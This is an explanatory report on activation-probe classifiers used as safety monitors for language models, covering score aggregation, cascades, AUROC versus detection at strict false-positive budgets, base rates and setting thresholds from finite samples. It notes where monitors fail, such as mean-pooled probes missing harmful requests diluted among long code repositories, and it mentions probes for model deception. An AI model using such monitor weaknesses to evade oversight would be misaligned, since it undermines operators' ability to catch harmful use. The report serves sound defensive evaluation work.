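# Calibration and false-positive rates at strict thresholds for safety classifiers built on model internals

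## How a classifier on model internals turns activations into an alarm

Before a language model replies, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. These contain information about the text's content, and a very small classifier can often use them to detect whether a conversation is harmful. Such a classifier, called a *probe*, is trained on the activations without changing the model. The probe gives each conversation a score, and the monitoring system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

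Developers use such monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and researchers have built them for other targets, such as deception by the model. Nearly everything people type into a chatbot is harmless, so a monitor that blocks one harmless conversation in twenty would drive users away, however well it spots the dangerous ones. It therefore matters whether a monitor still catches dangerous conversations when the operator limits false alarms to one in a hundred harmless conversations, or one in a thousand.

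### From tokens to one score

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, as described in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). To find weaknesses, they wrote some tricky test messages by hand. In one, a user has fetched a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asks whether that was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Tracing that message through a probe shows where a false alarm can come from.

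The model first splits the message into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. McKenzie and colleagues monitored Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector. They used the vectors from layer 31, which they picked by cross-validation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also uses a single layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) joins the vectors from all layers and reports that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

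A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With three numbers instead of 8,192, an activation vector of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), weights of (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) and a constant of −1.0 give

2.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0.5 becomes 0.62. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights on labelled examples until harmful texts tend to get high outputs and harmless texts low ones.

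That is the calculation for one token. A message has many, and the alarm needs a single number. Suppose (the values are invented) that five tokens of the delivery message have weighted sums of −3.0, −2.0, 4.0, −2.5 and −1.5, with the 4.0 at "emergency". The score depends heavily on how the probe combines them:

| Rule for combining tokens | Combined sum | Score after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.0 | 0.27 |
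| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Highest mean of two neighbouring tokens | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Last token only | −1.5 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.9, only the maximum raises an alarm. The weights are the same in all four rows.

The best rule for combining token scores seems to depend on the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues worked with texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. The mean did nearly as well as their two best rules, both weighted averages, while using only the last token did consistently badly. Kramár and colleagues tested much longer prompts, with harmful requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. A linear probe with a mean missed 99.13% of these attacks, presumably because a few harmful tokens hardly move an average over so many harmless ones. A linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73%, but it raised alarms on 13.55% of the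 harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the mean. The researchers set each probe's threshold separately on validation data, so the comparison also reflects the choice of thresholds. Still, more false alarms are to be expected from a maximum, because taking it over a million tokens gives a harmless text many chances to cross the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues needed a rule that works while the model is still writing. Their probe produces a value at every token. In training they averaged the weighted sums over windows of 16 tokens, and in operation they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The smoothing keeps one spurious token from flagging a whole exchange, but an exchange is still flagged if the smoothed value crosses the threshold once. The share of harmless tokens that cross the threshold can therefore differ greatly from the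 share of harmless exchanges that are flagged. An error rate means little without its *alarm unit*, which is what an alarm is counted against, such as a token, a turn, a conversation or a whole task.

### What the probe costs and what an alarm sets off

The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that a probe that leaves the model unchanged needs no additional forward pass (a run of the text through the model). The monitored model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues put this at 8,192 arithmetic operations per token for their mean probe. Running Llama-3.3-70B a second time as a separate monitor takes about 140 billion, roughly 17 million times as many. For an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues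 estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

These figures leave out training, which can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The low cost of running a probe is a reason to run one on every conversation and decide afterwards what to do with the alarms, but not a reason to rely on the probe alone.

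*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) lists the usual responses to an alarm: halting the reply, passing the case to a stronger automatic checker, or calling in a human reviewer. The choice strongly affects how many false alarms are tolerable. A false alarm that triggers a refusal denies a harmless user an answer, while one that triggers a second classifier uses some of the operator's computing time, and the user may notice nothing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a probe used as a first filter could reasonably flag 20 to 40% of harmless cases, a rate far too high for a probe that blocks users directly. The tolerable rate for human review is somewhere in between, because reviewers' time is limited.

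In a *cascade*, a monitor that uses little compute sees all traffic and sends suspicious cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system lets a conversation through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and has a language model decide if it scores in between. Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold. When an exchange exceeds it, a second classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted combination of both outputs determines the result. In both designs, users experience the error rate of the whole cascade, while the probe's own error rate mostly determines how much the second stage has to process.

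### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a monitor has scored 10,000 conversations and people have established which of them were really harmful. With one threshold fixed, every conversation falls into one of four cells:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

Most of the vocabulary comes from this table.

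- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 60 of 100, or 60%. Papers also call it the detection rate or recall.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct: 60 of 159, or about 38%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

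The false-positive rate (FPR) is different from the share of alarms that are false. In this table, the FPR is 1%, but 62% of the alarms are false. The *flag rate*, the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, is 159 of 10,000, or about 1.6%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.6%, but it is close to worthless as a guide because a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 99%.

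TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table. If harmful conversations became ten times rarer but were otherwise the same, neither rate would change. Precision uses both rows, so it would drop, which is why a low base rate is such a problem. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives both facts from the score distributions of harmful and harmless conversations.

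### The ROC curve and AUROC

Sameni observes that once the probe and the test data are fixed, only the threshold is left to choose, and it determines all four cells of the confusion matrix. For example, suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | TPR | FPR |
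|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of FPR and TPR at one threshold. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve joins the six points, plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge.

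The area under the curve, AUROC, compresses it into one number. There is a way to compute it without drawing anything. Pair every harmful example with every harmless one, which makes nine pairs here, and count the pairs in which the harmful example has the higher score:

- 0.9 beats 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, for 3 points.
- 0.7 loses to 0.8 and beats 0.4 and 0.1, for 2 points.
- 0.4 loses to 0.8, ties with 0.4 and beats 0.1, for 1.5 points.

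The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is about 0.72. Measuring the area under the plotted curve gives 13/18, which is the same number. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the two calculations always agree, and identifies the pair count as an established statistic, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney u. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one,

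AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The formula doesn't include a threshold, but an operator still has to pick one. An operator who tolerates no false alarms on these six examples has to use the threshold in the 0.85 row, which catches one of the three harmful conversations.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.72. But the top example's score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and anyone who read the score as a probability would draw a different conclusion about that example.

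Scores can be taken that way only to the extent that they have good *probability calibration*, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of 0.8, which should go with an event that happens close to 80% of the time. The sigmoid puts a probe's output between 0 and 1, like a probability, but doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes' scores with labels assigned by OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the probes mostly understated the stakes. This affected their cascade, in which they wanted to send the cases the probe was least certain about to a larger model. Because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the greatest uncertainty, they chose the cases nearest the median score instead.

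Many papers on probes use "calibrate" to mean setting a threshold to meet a target rate, such as a false-positive rate (FPR). This doesn't check whether examples that score 0.8 are positive 80% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues "calibrated" their thresholds to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a threshold "calibrated to 2% FPR". In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, the step named "Calibrate the threshold" finds the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate on validation data within a budget, then holds it fixed on the test data.

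The plain name for this is *threshold setting*: choosing a threshold from harmless data so as to meet a *false-positive budget*, the highest FPR the operator will accept. In the simplest case the operator scores 1,000 harmless conversations, sorts the scores and, for a budget of 1%, places the threshold at the eleventh-highest, which leaves ten above it if there are no ties. (Kramár and colleagues do without a fixed budget. They minimise a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic weigh ten times as much as missed attacks.)

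A monitor can pass one test and fail the other. After the halving, a threshold of 0.425 raises exactly the alarms that 0.85 raised before, so threshold setting is unaffected even though every probability is half what it was. Conversely, if 1% of traffic is harmful, a monitor that gave every conversation a score of 0.01 would have perfect probability calibration but could not distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. From here on, this report uses the two names separately, even where a paper calls both "calibration".

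The threshold determines how many harmless users get a refusal and how many cases go to a reviewer. Probability calibration matters when an operator uses the classifier's probability itself, for instance to weigh the cost of a review against the chance that the case is harmful.

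## Why a high AUROC leaves detection at a strict threshold undetermined

An operator with a false-positive budget of 1% runs the monitor at one point on its ROC curve, whereas AUROC depends on the whole curve. The curve spans false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so the area under it is also its average height. AUROC is therefore the average TPR over all false-positive rates, an interpretation that *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* sets out for medical tests. If TPR(u) stands for the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is u, then

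AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du.

AUROC is the true-positive rate averaged equally over all false-positive rates (FPRs), including 40% and 90%, at which nobody would run a monitor. FPRs from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, and the curve can't rise above 1, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. FPRs below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001.

### How much a given AUROC guarantees

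A probe for high-stakes conversations can have an AUROC of 0.98 and still detect nothing when false positives are limited to 1% of harmless traffic. This would happen if about 2% of harmless traffic mentioned emergencies in passing, like the food-delivery message in the previous section, and the probe scored all of it above every high-stakes conversation. If the probe scored the other 98% below every high-stakes conversation, a random high-stakes conversation would score higher than a random harmless one 98% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.98. But to stay within the 1% limit, the threshold would have to lie among the scores of the 2% that mentions emergencies, and every high-stakes conversation would fall below it.

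A short calculation gives the general limit. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so the TPR never falls as the FPR rises. If the TPR at a budget a is T, the curve is at most T high to the left of a and at most 1 high to the right. Hence

AUROC ≤ a·T + (1 − a), or, rearranged, T ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/a.

For an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR budget of 1%, the right-hand side is −4, so the TPR could be zero. Only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees any detection at 1% FPR. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at 1% FPR, but guarantees no detection at 0.1% FPR.

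A low AUROC also leaves detection at a strict threshold undetermined. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a particular user's data was in a model's training set. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Their average accuracy is the same and A's AUROC is barely above one half, but A reveals with certainty whether some users' data was in the training set, while B is practically useless.

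Carlini and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it (its prediction error) is low. Against an image classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, where the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%.

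An attacker's reason for wanting low FPRs when extracting training data doesn't fully apply to safety monitors. The attacker loses little by missing an example, but a safety monitor is supposed to catch requests for help with a weapon. Safety monitors need low FPRs because they screen so much harmless traffic.

### Three monitors with the same AUROC

The emergency example is contrived, but ordinary score distributions can also give very different detection rates at the same AUROC. In a standard model, scores before the sigmoid are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for harmless inputs and mean m and standard deviation s for harmful ones. Fixing the harmless mean and standard deviation loses no generality, because shifting or stretching all scores together doesn't change their ranking.

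To get the AUROC, draw one harmful and one harmless score independently and subtract. The difference is normal with mean m and variance 1 + s², so the probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The false-positive budget determines the threshold z, which is 2.33 for a budget of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The share of harmful scores above it is

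TPR = Φ((m − z) / s).

For an AUROC of 0.95, m / √(1 + s²) has to be 1.645. With s = 1 this makes m equal to 2.33, which happens to coincide with the 1% threshold, so the monitor catches half of the harmful cases. Other values of s need a different m to reach the same AUROC:

| Spread s | Mean m | TPR at 20% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 98% | 87% | 16% | 0.6% |
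| 1 | 2.33 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 92% | 88% | 75% | 62% |

At 10% FPR the three monitors have almost the same TPR, but at 0.1% one catches about a hundred times as many harmful cases as another. With s = 0.5, the harmful scores cluster around 1.84, which is higher than about 97% of harmless scores, but few reach 2.33, the threshold for 1% FPR. With s = 2, many harmful scores are far above the harmless ones, while others overlap with typical harmless scores. These low scores reduce the TPR at lenient thresholds, so the AUROC is no higher.

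A higher AUROC helps, but the TPR can still fall sharply at a strict threshold. With s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.99, the TPR is 83% at 1% FPR and 58% at 0.1%. The monitor in the bottom row of the table has an AUROC of 0.95 but a TPR of 62% at 0.1% FPR, so an operator limited to that FPR who chose by AUROC would pick the worse monitor.

The model assumes that high scores among harmless inputs become rare as quickly as they would in a normal distribution. Real traffic may well contain more unusual but harmless inputs with very high scores, which would make the TPR at a strict threshold lower than in the table. *Beyond AUROC* (Gao and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this kind in detectors built on model internals.

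### How rarity changes what an alarm means

How strict the budget has to be depends on the base rate. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has a TPR of 50%. In a million conversations, it catches 50 of the 100 harmful ones. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is correct. At an FPR of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 is correct.

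This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. With π for the base rate,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives a simpler form:

correct alarms : false alarms = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPR / FPR).

Raising the TPR from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio of TPR to FPR, and the TPR can't go higher. Reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.05% multiplies the ratio by twenty. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the TPR has to be 9,999 times the FPR for half of all alarms to be correct, so a monitor that catches 50% of positives needs an FPR of about 0.005% or lower.

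Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it catches 70%, that share falls only to 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are correct even at full detection. He concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

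The number of false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Based on these, he thought most operators would probably lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. In a cascade, where a second automatic monitor checks the alarms, one correct alarm in 200 may still be acceptable.

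He also calculated the probability that a case without an alarm is harmless, and saw no cause for concern because it is always close to 1. But it is that high almost entirely because harmful cases are rare. In the example with a million conversations, 1 in 10,000 is harmful overall, and about 1 in 20,000 is harmful among those the monitor doesn't flag, even though the monitor misses half of the harmful conversations.

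High precision is hard to reach when harmful cases are rare, even for the bell-curve monitor with s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.99. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, getting half the alarms right requires a threshold with an FPR of about 0.002%, where the TPR is only about 21%. Few test sets could check these figures, because they depend on the shape of the curves far into the tail, but they suggest that even a monitor that ranks cases very well may not be precise enough for its alarms to trigger action automatically.

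### Measures for the strict end of the curve

The most direct alternative to AUROC is the TPR at a fixed FPR. Evaluators must choose the FPR before comparing monitors and have enough harmless data to find the matching threshold, which is difficult at 0.1% (see the next section). This metric also describes only one point on the ROC curve. The monitor with the higher TPR at 1% FPR can have the lower TPR at 0.1%, so the full curve on logarithmic axes is also useful to an operator who might later lower the allowed FPR.

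Partial AUROC is a compromise between using one point on the ROC curve and using the whole curve. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed measuring the area over only the relevant range of FPRs. For FPRs from 0 to a budget a, the partial area is the integral of TPR(u) from 0 to a. Like the full area, it is a probability over random pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. It is the probability that the harmful case scores higher and the harmless case is among the top share a of harmless scores. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* gives the general form.

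A raw partial area is hard to interpret because its maximum is the width of the FPR range. For the monitor with s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.95, the partial area up to 1% FPR is about 0.0037 out of a possible 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 gives 37%, the average TPR over all FPR budgets up to 1%. McClish also proposed a rescaling, described in *pROC*, a paper on a software package for ROC analysis, in which random scores get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1 whatever the range. On that scale, the same monitor gets about 0.69.

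The choice of FPR range for partial AUROC can affect the result of a comparison. McClish compared readings of head scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was significant at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%, according to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* adds that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power. Training to optimise partial AUROC has had mixed results. In an exploratory test on a probe that predicts refusals, Gao found that optimising the area up to 10% FPR lowered the AUROC but raised detection at 10% FPR. Optimising the area up to 5% FPR made detection worse.

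A precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR at every threshold. It shows reviewers what share of alarms are worth reading, but that share depends on the base rate, which in a test set usually reflects how researchers put the set together. At 50% TPR and 1% FPR, precision is 98% on a test set that is half harmful and 0.5% on traffic with one harmful case in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because the true base rate is often unknown.

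Many papers nevertheless recommend the area under this curve, AUPRC, whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 publications that make the claim, 167 of them without citing anything for it, and argue that it is wrong. They show that, if t runs over the scores of harmful cases,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

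AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / flag rate(t).

AUPRC gives false positives at high thresholds much more weight than AUROC does, because calculating precision involves dividing by the flag rate. Suppose a harmless case ranks just above a harmful one and a better probe swaps them. AUROC rises by one pair out of all harmful-harmless pairs, wherever the swap happens. Precision at the harmful case rises from 1/2 to 1 if the two were at the very top of the list. If they were at ranks 1,000 and 1,001, with 80 harmful cases down to that point, it rises only from 80/1,001 to 80/1,000. AUPRC averages these precisions over all harmful cases, so improvements at the top of the list raise it most.

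McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes do more harm, not just on how rare positives are. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are worse, as in picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUROC where misses are worse, as in early cancer screening. Safety monitors don't fit neatly into either category, because both kinds of error can be harmful. AUPRC also has a drawback when the data contain groups with different base rates, because it tends to favour improvements in the group with more positives. For a safety monitor, this could mean progress on a topic where harmful requests are common in the test set and none on a topic where they are rare.

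### Setting a threshold from costs

If an operator can put a price on both errors, no budget is necessary. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed harmful case. The average cost per conversation at threshold t is

cost(t) = π·c_miss·(1 − TPR(t)) + (1 − π)·c_FA·FPR(t).

To find the best rule, consider only the conversations with scores very close to some value x. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the densities of harmful and harmless scores there, that is, the heights of the two bell curves. Raising an alarm on these conversations costs (1 − π)·f₀(x)·c_FA, because the harmless ones become false alarms. Staying silent costs π·f₁(x)·c_miss. An alarm is the cheaper option when

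f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − π)·c_FA / (π·c_miss).

The left-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common the score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Costs determine only where to set the cut-off on this ratio. A fixed FPR budget leads to the same kind of rule. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Carlini and colleagues use to build their attack, the best test at any given FPR is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio.

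The table applies this to the monitor with s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.99, at one harmful case in 10,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | FPR | TPR | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.12% | 60% | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.95% | 83% | 1 in 116 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.0% | 95% | 1 in 527 |

An operator who adopts a 1% budget for this monitor has in effect decided that a miss is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Some popular methods for choosing a threshold also weigh misses against false alarms without stating the ratio. The Youden index, for example, picks the threshold at which TPR minus FPR is greatest. For these bell curves, the likelihood ratio at that threshold is 1, so at this base rate the index treats a miss as equal to about 10,000 false alarms. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* criticises the index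 for ignoring both the base rate and the consequences of errors, but concedes that those consequences are hard to quantify. The consequences of a missed weapons request are surely even harder to quantify, which may be why operators tend to work with budgets.

Thresholding the score is the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio only if the ratio rises with the score. For the monitor with s = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.95, the ratio peaks at about 19 near a score of 2.45 and then falls, because the harmless curve has the longer tail. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, an alarm requires a ratio of about 100. No score reaches that ratio, so the best policy is to switch the monitor off.

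Probability calibration offers a shortcut. If the monitor outputs a well-calibrated probability p that a conversation is harmful, Bayes' rule turns the condition into

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

The operator then doesn't need the densities or a separate base rate, because the probability p already includes both. But if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cut-off is about 0.1%, so the probabilities have to be accurate there, and good calibration around 50% doesn't ensure that.

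### When AUROC is the right measure

All these alternatives require information that a researcher often doesn't have. Someone testing whether a model's activations distinguish deceptive from honest answers may have no product in mind, and so no budget, base rate or costs. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC in this situation, because the researcher has no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another.

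AUROC also makes better use of small test sets. With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, there are 100,000 harmful-harmless pairs, all of which affect AUROC. The TPR at 0.1% FPR depends on a threshold that a single harmless conversation can move, so it may vary greatly from one sample to the next. AUROC is therefore often more informative for comparing dozens of layers on a small dataset, even though it is less relevant to practical use.

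Gao accepts ranking performance on held-out data as evidence that a representation carries a signal, but asks for a fixed threshold and measured error rates before calling a probe a valid alarm. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise use detection at a low, explicitly stated FPR as their main measure and keep AUROC as a complementary measure of ranking.

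## Setting a strict threshold from a finite sample

Measuring detection at an FPR of 1% requires a threshold whose true FPR is 1%. The simple procedure described earlier scores 1,000 harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score. This threshold estimates a high *quantile* of the harmless scores, the value that 99% of them don't exceed.

The few highest-scoring conversations determine the threshold. The scores of the 989 conversations below it could change without moving it, as long as they stayed below. But if three of those conversations had been messages with very high scores, like the one about emergency exit doors, the threshold would have risen to what is now the eighth-highest score. For a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the second-highest score.

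The threshold was chosen to put ten of the 1,000 scores above it, so the 1% FPR on these data isn't a measurement. The operator needs to know the *true FPR*, the share of all harmless traffic that scores above the threshold, and can estimate it on new data or calculate how far it is likely to be from the budget.

### Measuring the FPR of a fixed threshold

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold, runs the monitor on 500 new harmless prompts and gets 5 false alarms. The observed FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% interval for the true FPR is about 0.3% to 2.3%. The true FPR could be well below a 1% limit or more than twice that limit. With 50 false alarms in 5,000 prompts, the interval would be 0.74% to 1.3%.

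This Clopper-Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of false alarms among independent prompts. The upper limit is the FPR at which the probability of 5 or fewer false alarms is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the FPR at which the probability of 5 or more is 2.5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) expresses both limits as quantiles of Beta distributions, which are distributions over values from 0 to 1. Here the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(5, 496) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(6, 495).

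A common textbook formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on a normal approximation and gives 0.13% to 1.87%. When there are no false alarms, its interval has zero width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula is unreliable even in many cases where textbooks call it safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) extends the warning to language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples, and finds that bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data, also perform poorly there. The exact interval, by contrast, is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, one of two that Brown and colleagues recommend for small samples, gives 0.43% to 2.3%. Its upper limit, which matters most for a budget, is nearly the same as the exact interval's.

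If there are no false alarms, a simpler rule applies. At a true FPR of p, the probability of seeing none among n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So zero false alarms in 500 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true FPR is below about 0.6%. Drug researchers use this *rule of three* for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. (It is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% in each tail, which makes the upper limit about 3.7/n.)

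### Choosing a threshold that keeps to its budget

These intervals apply to a threshold that has already been chosen. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) studied how to choose a threshold whose true FPR will probably stay within a set limit. They first simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class they wanted to protect from false alarms, and on each one picked the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. When they read thresholds off the ROC curve of a separate test set, all of the thresholds met the limit on that set, but about 30% had a true FPR above it.

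They solve this with a stricter threshold. To see how much stricter it has to be, suppose the operator has scores for m harmless inputs and sets the threshold at the r-th largest.

1. For any score s, let q(s) be the share of all harmless traffic that scores above s. This is the true FPR of a threshold at s.
2. If there are no ties, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random harmless conversation. One per cent of harmless conversations are in the top 1% and so have a q below 0.01, and the same goes for any other share. The shape of the score distribution makes no difference.
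3. The m scores therefore correspond to m independent uniform numbers, and the r-th largest score corresponds to the r-th smallest q.
4. That q is above the budget α exactly when at most r − 1 of the m conversations come from the top share α of harmless traffic. Each conversation does so with probability α, so their number is binomial.

Hence

Pr(true FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j)·α^j·(1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

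where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. This is the upper tail of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, so the true FPR follows that distribution. Its mean is r/(m + 1).

If the threshold is set at the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(11, 990) distribution. It is between about 0.55% and 1.8% in 95% of samples, and above 1% in 58% of them. For a budget of 0.1%, with the threshold at the second-highest score, the true FPR is between 0.02% and 0.56% in 95% of samples, and over budget in 74% of them.

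Scores can tie, for example when a system rounds them. If the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, Gao shows that the true FPR then tends to be lower than the Beta distribution implies, so the bound still holds. Suppose 3% of harmless conversations get the maximum score of 1.00 and the threshold is also 1.00. A monitor that requires a score above the threshold never raises an alarm, but one that also accepts a score equal to it has an FPR of 3%.

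The operator picks a small acceptable probability δ, such as 5%, that the threshold will be over budget, and takes the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. With 1,000 conversations, a budget of 1% and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, because the sum is 2.9% for r = 5 and 6.6% for r = 6.

The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score, r = 1. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)^m, the probability that the sample contains nothing from the top share α. Requiring (1 − α)^m ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

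m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, the smallest samples are:

| False-positive budget | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

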